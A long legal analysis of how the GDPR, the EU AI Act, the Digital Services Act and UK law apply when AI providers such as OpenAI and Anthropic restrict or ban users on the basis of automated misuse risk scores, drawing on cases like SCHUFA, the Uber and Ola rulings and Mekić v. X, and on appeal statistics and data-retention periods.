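Article 22 of the GDPR deals with automated decisions. It comes down to five questions:

1. Has a company made a decision about a person?
2. Was the decision solely automated, with no meaningful human part in it?
3. Does it have legal effects for the person, or affect them in a similarly significant way?
4. Does one of three exceptions apply?
5. If so, has the company provided the required safeguards?

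If the answer to any of the first three is no, Article 22 doesn't apply. If all three answers are yes, the decision is unlawful unless it falls under an exception. The company can't wait for someone to object, because Article 22 is a prohibition that applies even if nobody invokes it, according to the CJEU's *Judgment of the Court (First Chamber)* (2023), better known as *SCHUFA*. (The CJEU is the Court of Justice of the European Union.)

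The exceptions cover decisions that are necessary for a contract with the person, authorised by EU or national law, or based on the person's explicit consent. Under the contract and consent exceptions, the company must at least let the person obtain human intervention, state their point of view and contest the decision. A law that authorises automated decisions must set out its own suitable safeguards.

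Human review can therefore come before or after a restriction. If an employee properly examines an account before restricting it, the decision isn't solely automated and Article 22 doesn't apply. Reviewing the account afterwards, when the user asks, is enough only if one of Article 22's exceptions applies. Reviewing only on request is much cheaper, because few banned users appeal.

None of the exceptions clearly covers misuse scores. A provider could argue that automated bans are necessary for its contracts, since it couldn't run the service without enforcing its terms. European regulators accept in their guidelines that volume can make automation necessary, as when a job advertisement attracts tens of thousands of applications. That reasoning might cover accounts that Anthropic closes within minutes of sign-up. It is weaker for established accounts suspected of serious misuse, if there are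 few enough for staff to review.

Relying on consent is no easier for a provider. A user who ticks a box accepting the terms of service hasn't explicitly agreed to let software ban her, and consent doesn't count as freely given if she can't use the service without it.

A provider can use the exception for decisions authorised by law only if an actual law authorises its decisions. The GDPR's preamble says that such a law may aim to ensure "the security and reliability of a service". The EU's AI Act requires makers of the most powerful models to reduce serious risks, but it doesn't mention automated account bans or set out safeguards for the people banned.

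Article 22 also restricts automated decisions based on sensitive data, including information about health, religion and political opinions. Even where an exception applies, a company needs explicit consent or a law serving a substantial public interest to base a decision on such data. Chat histories contain a lot of sensitive data. If a user's remarks about his psychosis raised his score for violence, the provider could be breaking this rule even if it had a good contractual argument for automating bans.

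### When one party scores and another decides

SCHUFA is a German company that scores people's creditworthiness for banks and other businesses. A lender refused a loan to a woman known in the case as OQ after SCHUFA gave it negative information about her. She asked SCHUFA to send her the data it held on her and to delete entries she considered wrong. The company told her the score and outlined its method, but kept the factors and their weights secret. It also said that its customers made the decisions.

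The CJEU held that producing the score was itself an automated decision, because lenders drew "strongly" on it. The German court had found that a low score led banks to refuse a loan in almost all cases. As Verfassungsblog (2023) pointed out, the ruling depends on that finding, so a score that lenders treated as one consideration among many might not count as an automated decision.

The judges also wanted to avoid leaving OQ without an explanation of her score. If only the bank's refusal counted as a decision, SCHUFA wouldn't owe her one, and the bank couldn't give her one because it didn't know how SCHUFA had calculated the score.

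Many AI providers also separate scoring from restricting, but the separation changes little when both happen inside one company. If OpenAI's safety team assigns the tiers and a product team's software applies the stricter refusal boundary, OpenAI has done both, and using several programs doesn't add human involvement. The arrangement falls outside Article 22 only if someone on the product team actually decides whether to apply the restriction.

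Microsoft's abuse scores are closer to the score in *SCHUFA*. Suppose a company that runs a chatbot on Azure suspends nearly every user who scores above 0.8. Under the ruling, Microsoft may have made the decision when it produced the score, even though it advises its customers to check other information before acting. Whether Microsoft is breaking the law would then depend on how its customers use the scores, so it has a reason to find out how often they suspend people on the score alone.

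Microsoft might argue that it only processes data on the customer's behalf. The GDPR puts most duties on the controller, the party that decides why and how to use the data, and SCHUFA was itself a controller. If Microsoft's argument succeeded, the chatbot company would owe the user an explanation and would have to get the details from Microsoft.

### The Uber and Ola drivers

The nearest precedent for a misuse ban comes from ride-hailing. Drivers, mostly from London, sued Uber and its competitor Ola in the Netherlands with the help of a drivers' union. The Amsterdam Court of Appeal ruled on three cases on 4 April 2023.

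In one of them, Uber had deactivated four drivers' accounts for alleged fraud. BDK Advokati's *Uber judgment*, a law firm's account, describes how software applied dozens of rules to detect signs of fraud before two members of Uber's risk team made the final decision. Uber's protocols required the staff to consider other facts as well as the software's output. Uber sent three of the drivers messages that gave no details of the alleged fraud, and told all four that the decision was final.

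The process Uber described involves more human review than OpenAI promises before it restricts an account. The lower court had accepted Uber's description because the drivers didn't contest it, according to EU Law Analysis (2021). The appeal court looked for evidence, but Uber couldn't show how its employees had influenced the outcome for three of the drivers, and nothing suggested that anyone had contacted those drivers or let them give their side. The court held that software alone had decided those three cases. Eurofound's *Amsterdam Court of Appeal rules Uber violated data protection rights* (2023) reports that in October a court ordered Uber to pay €584,000 for failing to comply, plus €4,000 for each further day.

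The remaining driver lost this part of his case. Uber had interviewed him before deactivating his account, which persuaded the court that a person had really been involved.

The comparison shows what kind of evidence the court found convincing, though the court didn't say that a company must always interview people first. An AI provider could keep similar evidence by recording what the reviewer read besides the flags, what she asked the user, and why she agreed or disagreed with the software, since two signatures on a form would prove little.

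Ola's drivers asked about a "fraud probability score", which resembles a misuse risk score more closely. *Leg het me nog één keer uit* (Metikoš, 2023), a commentary on all three rulings, explains that the court required the companies to disclose the factors in such decisions and their relative weight "at an aggregated level". The information had to be complete enough for drivers to understand the reasons for the decisions. Uber and Ola objected that this would expose trade secrets. Uber also warned that disclosure would help people get around its fraud checks, and an AI provider would make a similar argument. The court replied that withholding everything was neither necessary nor proportionate, since the companies could disclose part of the information.

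In August 2026 the Dutch data protection authority fined Uber €824,990,000, mainly over automated deactivations between 2018 and 2022. The case began with complaints from French drivers. According to *Automated decisions* (2026), a notice from the French regulator CNIL, the Dutch authority treated even temporary deactivations for suspected fraud as automated decisions, because drivers earned nothing while they were locked out.

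Uber is appealing the fine. The company says its policies include human reviews, according to Reuters' *Dutch regulator fines Uber $966 million for automating driver suspensions* (2026). The fine may be overturned, since an analysis cited in PPC Land's *Dutch regulator fines Uber 825 million euros over automated driver blocking* found that close to 40% of the total value of GDPR fines has been annulled or is under challenge.

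Drivers also have a stronger claim than most AI users, because they earned their living through the account. Someone who uses ChatGPT to plan holidays loses far less in a two-day suspension. But the decision undermines the idea that a restriction falls outside Article 22 simply because it is temporary or based only on suspicion.

### Reviewers who agree with the machine

European regulators say that human involvement must be more than a token gesture, and that the reviewer needs the authority and competence to change the decision. Draft guidance from the Dutch regulator, as summarised by PPC Land, adds that reviewers must actually use that authority when a case calls for it. That is hard to guarantee because people tend to trust a machine's suggestion, even on subjects they know well.

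In a 2023 experiment by Thomas Dratsch and colleagues, 27 radiologists assessed mammograms with suggestions that they believed came from an AI system. The researchers had deliberately made some of them wrong. Inexperienced radiologists gave the right answer about 80% of the time when the suggestion was correct and about 20% when it was wrong. Even the most experienced group's accuracy fell from 82% to about 45%. A reviewer who opens an account already labelled "high risk" is in a similar position, and she seldom learns whether she was right.

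Reviewers don't always defer, though. Maria De-Arteaga, Riccardo Fogliato and Alexandra Chouldechova (2020) studied child welfare staff in Pennsylvania who decided which reports to investigate. A technical fault had made their software show some wrong risk scores. The staff were less likely to follow its recommendation when the score was wrong, even though they didn't know about the fault. They could see other information about the family, whereas the radiologists had only the image and the suggestion. This is a good reason to show a misuse reviewer the user's contract, employer and earlier work as well as the flagged messages.

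Reviewers should usually agree with good software, so their rate of agreement alone doesn't show whether they are thinking for themselves. Combined with a random audit, it can reveal a problem. If the audit finds that 32 of every 100 accounts sent for review are innocent, and reviewers uphold 98 of every 100 restrictions, they are leaving at least 30 of those 32 accounts restricted.

A provider can also test its reviewers by adding accounts it knows to be innocent to the queue. If the reviewers restrict 45 out of 50 of these accounts, the provider would struggle to call the review meaningful, regardless of its protocols. Asking reviewers to write down their own view before they see the score should also help, although it takes longer.

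### The right to an explanation

People can't contest a decision they don't understand. When Article 22 of the GDPR covers a decision, Article 15(1)(h) entitles them to "meaningful information about the logic involved" and about the consequences. For years scholars disagreed about whether this required a general description of the system or an explanation of the particular decision.

The CJEU's *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025) settled most of that dispute. A mobile phone company had refused a customer, CK, a €10-a-month contract because an automated check by Dun & Bradstreet rated her a poor credit risk. Dun & Bradstreet later gave her information suggesting that her credit was very good. It said it had given certain facts about her equal weight, which didn't explain the refusal.

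The Court held that CK was entitled to an explanation of the procedure and principles the company had "actually applied" to her data. A formula or a list of every step in the calculation wouldn't be enough, because she couldn't be expected to understand it. But a company must still explain its system, however complex it is. The Court suggested that it might be enough to tell her how much the result would have changed if her personal data had been different.

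For a misuse score, that last kind of explanation is the most useful to innocent users and attackers alike. "Your account would not be restricted without the requests for exploit code" is fairly safe, since it names only a category. An attacker who is told "Two fewer requests would have kept you below the threshold" learns exactly how many requests he can make without being restricted. The Court offered the method as one possibility, so a provider could reasonably argue for the first version.

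Dun & Bradstreet also cited trade secrets to justify withholding information. The CJEU ruled that a company can't decide this itself. It must give the disputed information to the data protection authority or a court, which weighs both sides' interests and decides how much the person may see. Austrian law normally denied access whenever it would reveal a trade secret, and the Court found this incompatible with the GDPR because it fixed the result before those interests were weighed.

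The GDPR allows an outsider to read the secret evidence and order disclosure, which private appeals in the United States do not. Staff of data protection authorities are bound by professional secrecy, so OpenAI could show them its thresholds without making those thresholds public. The process is slow, however. An Austrian court decided in October 2019 that Dun & Bradstreet had explained too little, and CK was still trying to enforce that decision when the CJEU ruled more than five years later.

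The Amsterdam court held that the right to an explanation covers only decisions that are solely automated, so a company that adds proper human review no longer has to explain its software. Metikoš criticises this reading because software can shape a decision that a person formally makes, and notes that Austria's data protection authority took the broader view in 2020.

The user would still have the right of access to her personal data, which doesn't depend on Article 22. In *Dun & Bradstreet*, the Court said CK could use this right to obtain the credit profile the company had made of her. By the same reasoning, an AI user should be able to ask for her tier and her flags, although the provider can withhold parts whose disclosure would harm others' rights. The provider normally has a month to answer. The right of access is one of the few legal tools that could today uncover a restriction the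 user hasn't been told about.

The customer has to think of asking, however. The GDPR requires companies to tell people about automated decision-making when collecting their data, usually in a privacy notice, and again on request. Unlike US lending law, it does not expressly require a company to write to the customer within 30 days of acting against her.

### Extra checks, a stricter boundary and a ban

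For AI accounts, the second and third questions matter most, because *SCHUFA* defines "decision" so broadly that each of these measures probably counts as one.

| Restriction | Solely automated? | Significant effect? | Does Article 22 probably apply? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A week of extra checks | Usually | Seldom | No, unless the delays stop someone from working |
| Stricter refusal boundary | Often, as OpenAI promises manual review only in certain cases | Depends on the user's work | Yes for a security consultant, no for a translator |
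| Permanent ban | Depends on the provider and the case | Yes, because it ends a contract | Yes, unless someone properly reviewed the account first |

A ban is the clearest case of a decision with legal or similarly significant effects. In the Uber ruling, the Amsterdam court treated the end of a driver's agreement as a legal consequence, in addition to his lost income. Ending a paid subscription is also a legal consequence, even at $20 a month. *Dun & Bradstreet* concerned the refusal of an even cheaper contract, although nobody asked the Court to decide whether that refusal was significant enough.

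The stricter boundary is harder to classify because its effect varies widely between users. An Amsterdam court accepted in 2024 that a hidden restriction on an X account significantly affected a man who used the account for his profession. A security consultant whose requests Astra keeps refusing could make the same argument. The provider may not know her profession, and finding out would mean collecting more data about every user. It would be simpler to treat every decision to place an account under the stricter boundary as falling within Article 22.

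Extra checks on an account mostly fall outside the GDPR's rules on automated decisions, but the provider should watch for accounts where they accumulate. If new flags keep renewing the checks until a developer's product becomes unusable, the effect resembles a suspension.

Article 22 is poorly suited to emergencies, when a provider needs to cut off dangerous help before anyone has reviewed the account. After the Uber fine, a regulator might call that cutoff an unlawful automated decision. The provider can lower this legal risk by withholding only the dangerous answers until the review, which is less likely to affect the user significantly than locking the account. It would be better for lawmakers to expressly allow short automatic blocks and require prompt review, as the GDPR already permits them to do.

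### What a right to contest could contain

The GDPR requires companies to let people contest a decision, but it doesn't specify how long the company may take, what evidence it must consider or when the person should win. *The Right to Contest AI* (2021), by Margot Kaminski and Jennifer Urban, compares this right with other contestation procedures and classifies them by whether the law sets an open standard or detailed rules, and by whether it provides only a procedure or also a substantive right. The entries below, apart from the GDPR, are invented examples for AI accounts.

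| | Open standard | Detailed rule |
|---|---|---|
| Procedure only | A user may contest an automated ban (GDPR) | A second reviewer must decide within ten working days |
| Procedure and a substantive right | The provider must lift any restriction out of proportion to the risk | The provider must delete flags if login records show that a thief sent the messages |

Kaminski and Urban give the US law on credit card bills as one example of detailed rules. A cardholder has 60 days to dispute a charge in writing. The card company must normally resolve the dispute within two billing cycles, and can't collect the disputed amount in the meantime. Customers can tell without a lawyer whether the company has followed these steps.

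Detailed rules with a substantive right suit errors of fact better than errors of prediction. No rule can list every innocent reason for asking about a virus, so a reviewer judging a prediction needs an open standard and some freedom in applying it. The procedure can still be strict. A provider can promise a virologist that someone who didn't make the first decision will read her evidence by a set date, even though it can't guarantee that her appeal will succeed.

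One serious drawback of an open standard here is that the company writes the missing details. A provider could say that users can contest its decisions while offering a form that accepts 300 characters and no attachments, which would prevent a penetration tester from submitting her contract.

### Where the AI Act comes in

The EU's AI Act of 2024 adds two prohibitions that sound relevant. One bans social scoring, which means rating people over time on their social behaviour or personal characteristics and then treating them badly. It covers companies as well as governments, but applies only if the bad treatment is in a context unrelated to the one the data came from, or is unjustified or disproportionate to the behaviour.

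A provider that limits someone's access to a model because of how he used that model stays within one context. It would be riskier for Google to cut off his email and family photos because of a flag in Gemini. A San Francisco father lost access to both when Google closed his account over medical pictures of his son. A permanent ban for a few borderline questions could also be disproportionate.

The Act also bans AI systems that use only profiling or personality traits to predict whether someone will commit a crime. A misuse risk score is often a prediction of crime. But a score that rises because the user asked for working ransomware is based on the user's actions, and the Act allows systems that support a human assessment based on objective, verifiable facts linked to criminal activity. A score that rose because of the user's nationality, age or writing style would be much closer to what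 the Act forbids.

The European Commission's 2025 guidelines also suggest that this ban usually doesn't cover a company that profiles customers in its ordinary business, if any prediction of crime is incidental. An AI provider can't confidently rely on that, because the purpose of the score is to predict serious harm.

Article 86 of the final AI Act gives people a right to an explanation, which the draft lacked when Metikoš wrote in 2023. Someone significantly affected by a decision can ask what role an AI system played in it and what the main elements of the decision were. The right also applies when a person made the decision with the system's help, which avoids the problem with the Amsterdam court's reading of the GDPR. But it covers only systems on the Act's list of high-risk uses, such as hiring, credit scoring and border control. Deciding who may use a chatbot isn't on the list, so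 Article 86 has much the same gap as Colorado's statute.

### Changes in the EU and the UK

In November 2025 the European Commission proposed rewriting Article 22 as part of the Digital Omnibus, a package of changes to EU digital law. The new text would list the conditions under which companies may automate significant decisions, instead of giving people a right not to be subject to such decisions. The conditions would resemble today's exceptions, but a company could rely on the contract exception even if a human could have made the decision.

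That would remove the best argument against automated bans, that staff could have reviewed the account first. Users could still ask for human intervention afterwards, so the main cost to providers would be reviewing appeals. Providers would still have to show that the decision was necessary for the contract, and users could argue that closing an account ends a contract instead of performing it.

The proposal had not become law by August 2026. PPC Land, reporting on the Uber fine that month, described the text as still "in flux". The European Parliament and the member states must agree on the proposal before it can take effect. Until then, the present Article 22 applies.

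The UK has already made a similar change through the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025, which replaced the British version of Article 22 with rules that have applied since February 2026. Companies may now generally make significant decisions by software alone if they provide safeguards, with tighter limits where the decision relies on sensitive data. A decision counts as solely automated if it had no meaningful human involvement, and companies judging whether it did must consider how far the decision was based on profiling.

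In return, British users get safeguards, which must include information about the decisions a company has taken about them and chances to respond, obtain human intervention and contest the result. A provider that applied a stricter refusal boundary to a London security consultant without telling her would struggle to comply, because she couldn't respond to a decision she didn't know about.

The Act also lets companies use personal data to prevent crime without the usual weighing of their interests against the individual's. A company that relies on this exemption may not make a significant decision by software alone. A provider that wants to automate its bans must therefore do the weighing, even though the exemption seems well suited to misuse scores.

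## Giving reasons and appeals to suspended users: EU platform law

The EU's Digital Services Act (DSA), which has applied in full since February 2024, requires many online services to write to people after restricting them, which the GDPR does not expressly require. It also protects companies, not only individuals. But legislators wrote it mainly for social networks, marketplaces and search engines, so a restricted AI user's rights under it depend on which part of the product they were using.

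### What each kind of service owes a restricted user

The act places more duties on online platforms than on other hosting services. A hosting service, such as a cloud drive, stores information for its users. An online platform, such as a social network, is a hosting service that also spreads users' information to the public.

Article 17 requires every hosting service to send a user a statement of reasons if it suspends their account, or withdraws all or part of its service, because it considers their content illegal or against its terms. The service must send the statement by the day the restriction starts. The statement must describe the measure, the facts behind it, any use of automation, the rule involved and the ways to challenge the decision. The duty applies only if the service has the user's contact details, so OpenAI wouldn't have to send a statement to a pupil it knows only by a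 safety identifier.

Online platforms have three further duties, although small companies are generally exempt. Article 20 requires them to offer a free complaint system for at least six months after the decision, and software alone may not decide complaints. Article 21 lets users take a dispute to an independent body certified by a national regulator. The platform must cooperate with that body in good faith but isn't bound by its decision.

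Article 23 of the Digital Services Act requires platforms to suspend users who frequently post manifestly illegal content, but only after a warning. The platform must consider the violations' share of the user's total activity, their seriousness and, where possible, the user's intent. AI providers should also consider violations as a share of total activity, because ten flags mean much less for someone who has had 5,000 conversations than for someone who has had 20.

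### How the act classifies ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini

The European Commission can designate services with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU as "very large", which brings extra duties. It designated ChatGPT as a very large search engine on 31 August 2026. According to the Commission's *Commission designates ChatGPT, Reddit, Roblox under Digital Services Act*, OpenAI has until January 2027 to start assessing and reducing the risks ChatGPT poses, including those to fundamental rights, minors and public security. OpenAI's *EU Digital Services Act (DSA)* reports that about 185.6 million people in the EU use the search feature each month, roughly four times the threshold.

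The designation doesn't give a banned user an appeal, because Article 17 covers hosting services, Articles 20, 21 and 23 cover online platforms, and a search engine as such is neither. It could still help indirectly. Vermeulen and Lemoine (2026), in *What ChatGPT’s DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU*, argue that the chat function may be a "related system" that OpenAI must include in its risk assessment. If they are right, the Commission could ask how often OpenAI restricts innocent users. Outside researchers will also be able to request data if their work concerns risks to society at large.

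ChatGPT was the first AI chatbot designated under the DSA (Stanciuc, 2026, *ChatGPT becomes the first AI chatbot designated under the DSA*). Anthropic says its EU audience was "well below" the threshold for designation in the six months to October 2025. Google Search, Maps, Play, Shopping and YouTube are designated, but Gemini is not. Article 17 still applies, regardless of size, to any part of Claude or Gemini that counts as hosting.

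OpenAI and Anthropic describe the act's coverage of their services differently. OpenAI's *2025 EU Digital Services Act Transparency Report Cover Letter* lists the ordinary chat interface, web search, the developer forum, the video generator Sora 1 and GPTs, which are customised versions of ChatGPT that users can publish. It doesn't list the API. Anthropic's *EU Digital Services Act Transparency Report* (2026) says that only "some aspects" of Claude.ai fall under the act.

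The table applies the act's definitions to the main features. The classifications are interpretations, and a court could disagree with them.

| Feature | Likely class | What a restricted user is owed |
|---|---|---|
| Published GPTs and public forums | Online platform | Reasons, a complaint system and access to an outside dispute body |
| Chats shared by link | Hosting, or a platform if the public can easily find them | Reasons, and possibly the rest |
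| Private chats | Possibly hosting | Reasons at most |
| Web search | Search engine | None of these |

### The hidden restriction in *Mekić v. X*

In October 2023 other users told Danny Mekić, a legal academic in Amsterdam, that they could no longer find his account on X. He had posted about criticism of an EU plan to scan private chats for child abuse material, and X's software had flagged the post as possible child sexual exploitation. Without telling him, X removed his posts from search results and from the timelines of people who didn't follow him. When he complained, he got an automated reply. X's lawyers explained the restriction in January 2024, after he had sued, and said X had lifted it because the post broke no rule.

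Mekić paid for a premium X account and brought a small claim without a lawyer. In July 2024 the Court of Amsterdam (2024) ruled that X had broken its contract with him and awarded him $1.87, the part of his subscription fee for the time his account was restricted. X pointed to a term that let it suspend paid services "at any time and for any reason", but the judge held that the term was unfair to consumers, so X couldn't rely on it.

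The judge also found that X had violated Article 17. The automated reply didn't mention the restriction, and the lawyers' letter didn't explain how to challenge it. X argued that it handles too many posts to be expected to send such explanations. The judge answered that the act demands more of large platforms. But the judge declined to formally declare a breach of Article 17, because by then Mekić knew the reasons and had claimed no harm from the breach. A company can therefore withhold its reasons until a user sues and still avoid a formal ruling against it on this point.

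Mekić brought a separate case under the GDPR. According to the law firm Pinsent Masons, the court ordered X to explain the automated decision and give him insight into its "reputation scores", its labels and a system called Guano, which records the monitoring actions taken on an account. X faced a penalty of €4,000 for each day it failed to comply. An AI account's tier and history of flags are similar records, so a European user could request them under the GDPR and demand reasons under the DSA.

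Techdirt complained that the Article 17 ruling makes sites explain themselves to trolls, and that hidden restrictions on bad actors appear to be "effectively outlawed". Leerssen (2024), in *The DSA's first shadow banning case*, accepts that explanations could help criminals get around moderation, but points out that Article 17 has only narrow exceptions, such as one for misleading commercial content. He considers the danger mostly theoretical while platforms explain so little. Complaints to Germany's regulator support him on how little platforms explain. The regulator received 2,033 complaints about possible breaches of the act in 2025, and heise online's *DSA Report* says people mainly objected to poor explanations of account suspensions and content removals.

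The danger is more real for an AI provider that suspects someone of building a weapon, but Article 17 only requires reasons to be as specific as is "reasonably possible" in the circumstances. A provider could use that wording to justify leaving out the technical signals behind a flag, but not to justify giving no reasons.

Proving a silent restriction would also be harder for an AI user than it was for Mekić. Anyone could type his name into X's search box and see that he was missing from the results. Leerssen notes that subtler measures, such as showing posts to fewer people, are much harder for users to prove. It is similarly hard for a user to prove that an AI provider has made its model refuse more of their requests.

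### Private chats that nobody else sees

Suppose OpenAI cuts off a penetration tester in Lyon from ChatGPT's cyber capabilities because of her private chats. She has published nothing, so ChatGPT isn't acting as an online platform for her, and the Digital Services Act almost certainly gives her no right to a complaint system or an outside dispute body.

She has a better argument under Article 17, which applies even if the service doesn't publish her content. ChatGPT stores her chats and files, which looks like hosting, and losing cyber capabilities ends part of her service. OpenAI could reply that ChatGPT mainly generates answers and stores her messages only to support that. It could also say it restricted her because of a risk, not because her messages broke its terms.

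*Mekić* partly undermines the second reply, because the judge applied Article 17 even though X had also acted on a suspicion, about a post that turned out to be harmless. But X suspected a violation, while OpenAI tells users that extra checks don't necessarily mean they have broken a rule.

If private chat counts as hosting, a provider that bans a user for prohibited requests clearly has to give reasons. It probably also has to give reasons if it withdraws a capability because of what the user wrote. A week of extra checks probably doesn't require reasons, because a delay isn't a suspension of the service unless it makes the service unusable.

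These distinctions can give users banned for the same conduct different rights to complain. For example, OpenAI might ban two testers for the same kind of private request when only one has published a GPT. Her ban also removes her from a public platform, so she has a good claim to the Article 20 complaint system, while the other tester may have none. A provider can avoid this by offering everyone the same complaint procedure.

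The contract ruling in *Mekić* may be more useful for private chats, because it doesn't depend on hosting or publication. A consumer in the EU who pays for ChatGPT could also argue that a term allowing suspension for any reason is unfair. The argument would be weaker if the term listed specific grounds, or if the provider could show that the user's requests were dangerous. The ruling came from a lower court, so other courts don't have to follow it.

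### What the providers promise and report

OpenAI's *Transparency & content moderation*, a policy page updated in May 2026, says that after taking action against a user "we may notify you with details and reasons". Article 17 makes notice compulsory where it applies, so the policy commits OpenAI to less than the law requires.

OpenAI's point of contact for EU users is an AI chat on its help site, and the company also lists a US phone number. The DSA requires that users be able to choose a way of communicating that isn't purely automated. In *Mekić*, the court found that an email address on a help page wasn't enough and ordered X to provide a proper contact point, with a penalty of €100 for each day it failed to do so. OpenAI would have a similar problem if neither the chat nor the phone line led to a person.

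In its EU report for 2024, OpenAI described an automated system that tracks each account's history of violations and sends warnings. After repeated misuse, a user could lose access to one service or the whole account. OpenAI said that it "typically" found the violations that led to a termination through manual review, and that a person reviewed appeals. In the 2026 system card, OpenAI promises manual review only in certain cases. It may have automated more of the process since 2024, or it may handle cyber and biology cases differently from other violations.

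The act also requires companies to report how accurate their automated moderation is. In the error-rate section of its report, OpenAI wrote that a new version of its moderation model had improved by 42% on an internal test. That figure doesn't show how often the model was wrong before or after the change, or how many accounts OpenAI terminated by mistake.

OpenAI and Anthropic both publish their counts of restrictions and complaints in spreadsheets based on a Commission template. OpenAI files warnings under "suspension", so that category includes users who were only warned. OpenAI can also count several actions for one piece of content. Anthropic leaves out the parts of Claude.ai that it considers outside the act, and says the template is "not always suitable" for such a service. Its EU counts therefore can't be compared directly with the worldwide ban and appeal figures it also publishes.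 The headline figures in OpenAI's *Trust & transparency* cover government requests and child safety, but not bans or appeals.

A more useful template would separate warnings from suspensions and list complaints and reversals for each type of restriction. Readers could then see, for example, whether users win more appeals over cyber restrictions than over fraud bans.

### What outside reviewers have found

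Appeals Centre Europe is a dispute body certified by Ireland's media regulator. It covers six social media services but no AI chatbots. A grant from the trust that funds Meta's Oversight Board paid for its launch, and it charges platforms a fee for each case, as RTÉ reported. The centre's *Transparency Report* (2026) gives results for April 2025 to March 2026.

| Dispute | Decisions after seeing the content | Platform overruled |
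|---|---|---|
| Suspended account | Fewer than 150 | 35% |
| Removed content | Nearly 600 | 52% |
| Content left up after a complaint | More than 2,100 | 63% |
| All disputes | 2,907 | 59% |

The centre accepted more than 5,000 disputes about suspended accounts, but platforms sent the content it needed in fewer than 3% of them. Some platforms said they couldn't find it, and some sent only the user's profile description. If a platform sends nothing within 30 days, the centre can decide in the user's favour without a review. It did so 7,378 times, mostly in disputes about suspensions. Counting these default decisions would raise the overall overturn rate from 59% to 88%.

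Like Anthropic's appeal figures, neither rate measures how often platforms suspend the wrong people. Here, platforms also in effect decide which disputes the centre can examine. If they mostly send files in cases they expect to win, 35% understates the share of wrongful suspensions even among those disputed.

Figures from Meta's Oversight Board, which the company set up to review its moderation, are even harder to compare. The board picks a small number of important cases, so its overturn rate is weak evidence about ordinary suspensions. Its decisions can also be split, so the same case could count as a win for either the user or the company. In 2021, for example, the board upheld Facebook's suspension of Donald Trump but said the company was wrong to make it indefinite without clear criteria.

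A user who wins at the Appeals Centre may still not get the account back, because platforms can ignore the decision. Platforms also seldom report whether they have followed it. A decision takes 65 days on average, and the researcher in the earlier cost example would lose about $3,700 of work in that time.

The centre's method would need to change for suspensions based on misuse scores. The centre normally asks for the last piece of content that led to the suspension. This worked for a TikTok user in Romania. The centre found that the user's post wasn't hate speech, and TikTok accepted the decision. But the last conversation behind a misuse score may be trivial, so an outside reviewer would need to see all the flagged conversations and their context.

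An AI provider that agreed to outside review should also face a consequence for withholding the file. For most restrictions, the user could get access back. This is less risky than restoring access after a missed deadline, because attackers can't easily stop a provider from sending records it already has. For restrictions on dangerous biology capabilities, the provider could pay a penalty instead.

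## Deciding when a score expires

The Appeals Centre takes 65 days on average to decide a dispute. Many restrictions on AI accounts should end sooner than that without anyone complaining. Expiry involves three periods, and a provider can set each one separately:

- how long a restriction lasts;
- how long a flag counts towards the account's score;
- how long the provider keeps the record.

Suppose a provider suspends a penetration tester for seven days but counts her flags for a year. When she gets her account back, her score is almost the same, and one more flag could get her suspended again. A provider could also stop counting a flag after a month but keep the conversation for two years in case investigators need it.

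### How long restrictions last now

OpenAI's restrictions range from a seven-day loss of API access over cyber activity to permanent bans. Account-wide extra checks have no fixed length. In June 2026, OpenAI told users that these checks would end once their recent activity no longer met its criteria and a temporary period had run out, and that new risky activity could extend the period. By the end of July, it had removed this explanation from its article *Additional safety checks for biological and cybersecurity requests*. OpenAI may still apply the rule, but a user who reads the article today won't learn when the checks end.

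OpenAI imposes temporary suspensions without publishing their length. Its bans have no end date. Users can appeal a ban, but if they don't, OpenAI sets no date for reviewing it. According to OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* (2026), the company may also close a banned user's other accounts and try to stop the user from opening new ones.

Anthropic can apply more sensitive filters to people who repeatedly break its rules. Its *Our Approach to User Safety* says it may remove these filters "after a period of no or few violations". "Few" matters to a virologist whose work occasionally sets off a classifier, because a single new flag needn't keep the filters in place. Anthropic doesn't say how long the period is.

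The harshest restriction is the block on a safety identifier, which OpenAI says it cannot currently lift. A penetration tester who triggers the cyber limits through a developer's app can regain access in a week, while a pupil whose chemistry questions lead to a block loses access indefinitely. The risks in biology may justify a longer restriction, but not one that OpenAI can't undo after discovering a mistake. Until OpenAI can reverse these blocks, it should have a person confirm each one before it takes effect.

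### How long providers keep flags and scores

OpenAI keeps its API abuse-monitoring logs, which can include prompts, answers and classifier results, for up to 30 days by default. It can keep them longer if the law requires it or if it considers this reasonably necessary to protect its services or other people. A block on a safety identifier can therefore remain in place after the logs showing what caused it have been deleted under the default limit.

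According to Anthropic's *How long do you store my data?*, the company may store a chat for up to two years and the classifier's scores for up to seven if its systems flag the chat as a violation. *How long do you store my organization's data?* gives the same limits for business customers and the API, where Anthropic normally deletes chats within 30 days. Under an older version of its policy, Anthropic kept the scores for seven years for all products, whether or not it had flagged the chat.

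These are limits on storage. Anthropic doesn't say that a six-year-old score still affects anyone's account. But if such a score does, the user can't contest it properly, because Anthropic may keep a score for up to five years without the conversation behind it. A reviewer would see that a classifier once flagged a possible biological attack, but couldn't check whether the user was a student revising for an exam.

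A provider can avoid this by no longer counting a score once it deletes the conversation. That rule gives it some reason to store conversations for longer, which would be worse for privacy, so it also needs a fixed limit on storage. Users may also need the provider's copy. When a user deletes a chat, it disappears from her history immediately, even if Anthropic keeps the flagged text for two years. She may then have to answer for messages she can no longer read.

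Some customers don't let the provider keep anything. In August 2026 OpenAI previewed Private Safety Processing, which looks for misuse across a customer's requests while the content stays in storage that the customer controls. Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* (2026) contrasted it with Anthropic's 30-day retention requirement for business customers using its strongest models. With OpenAI's system, staff see only the type and severity of an alert, and a customer that wants to appeal can share its own records (OpenAI, *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models*, 2026). A customer that deletes its logs after a week would have little to share if the alert counted for six months, so OpenAI should tell customers how long alerts count.

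### Seven years, ten years or six months

American credit law limits how long negative information can count against someone. Section 605 of the Fair Credit Reporting Act, in the U.S. Code's *Requirements relating to information contained in consumer reports*, bars agencies from reporting bankruptcies after ten years and most other negative entries after seven. Agencies can report civil judgments and arrest records for longer if the time limit for suing hasn't run out, and they can report criminal convictions indefinitely.

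The section restricts what an agency may report but doesn't require it to destroy the record. Agencies may report older entries when someone applies for a loan of $150,000 or more, or for a job paying at least $75,000. An AI provider could likewise look further back before granting access to its most dangerous capabilities than before letting someone use an ordinary chatbot.

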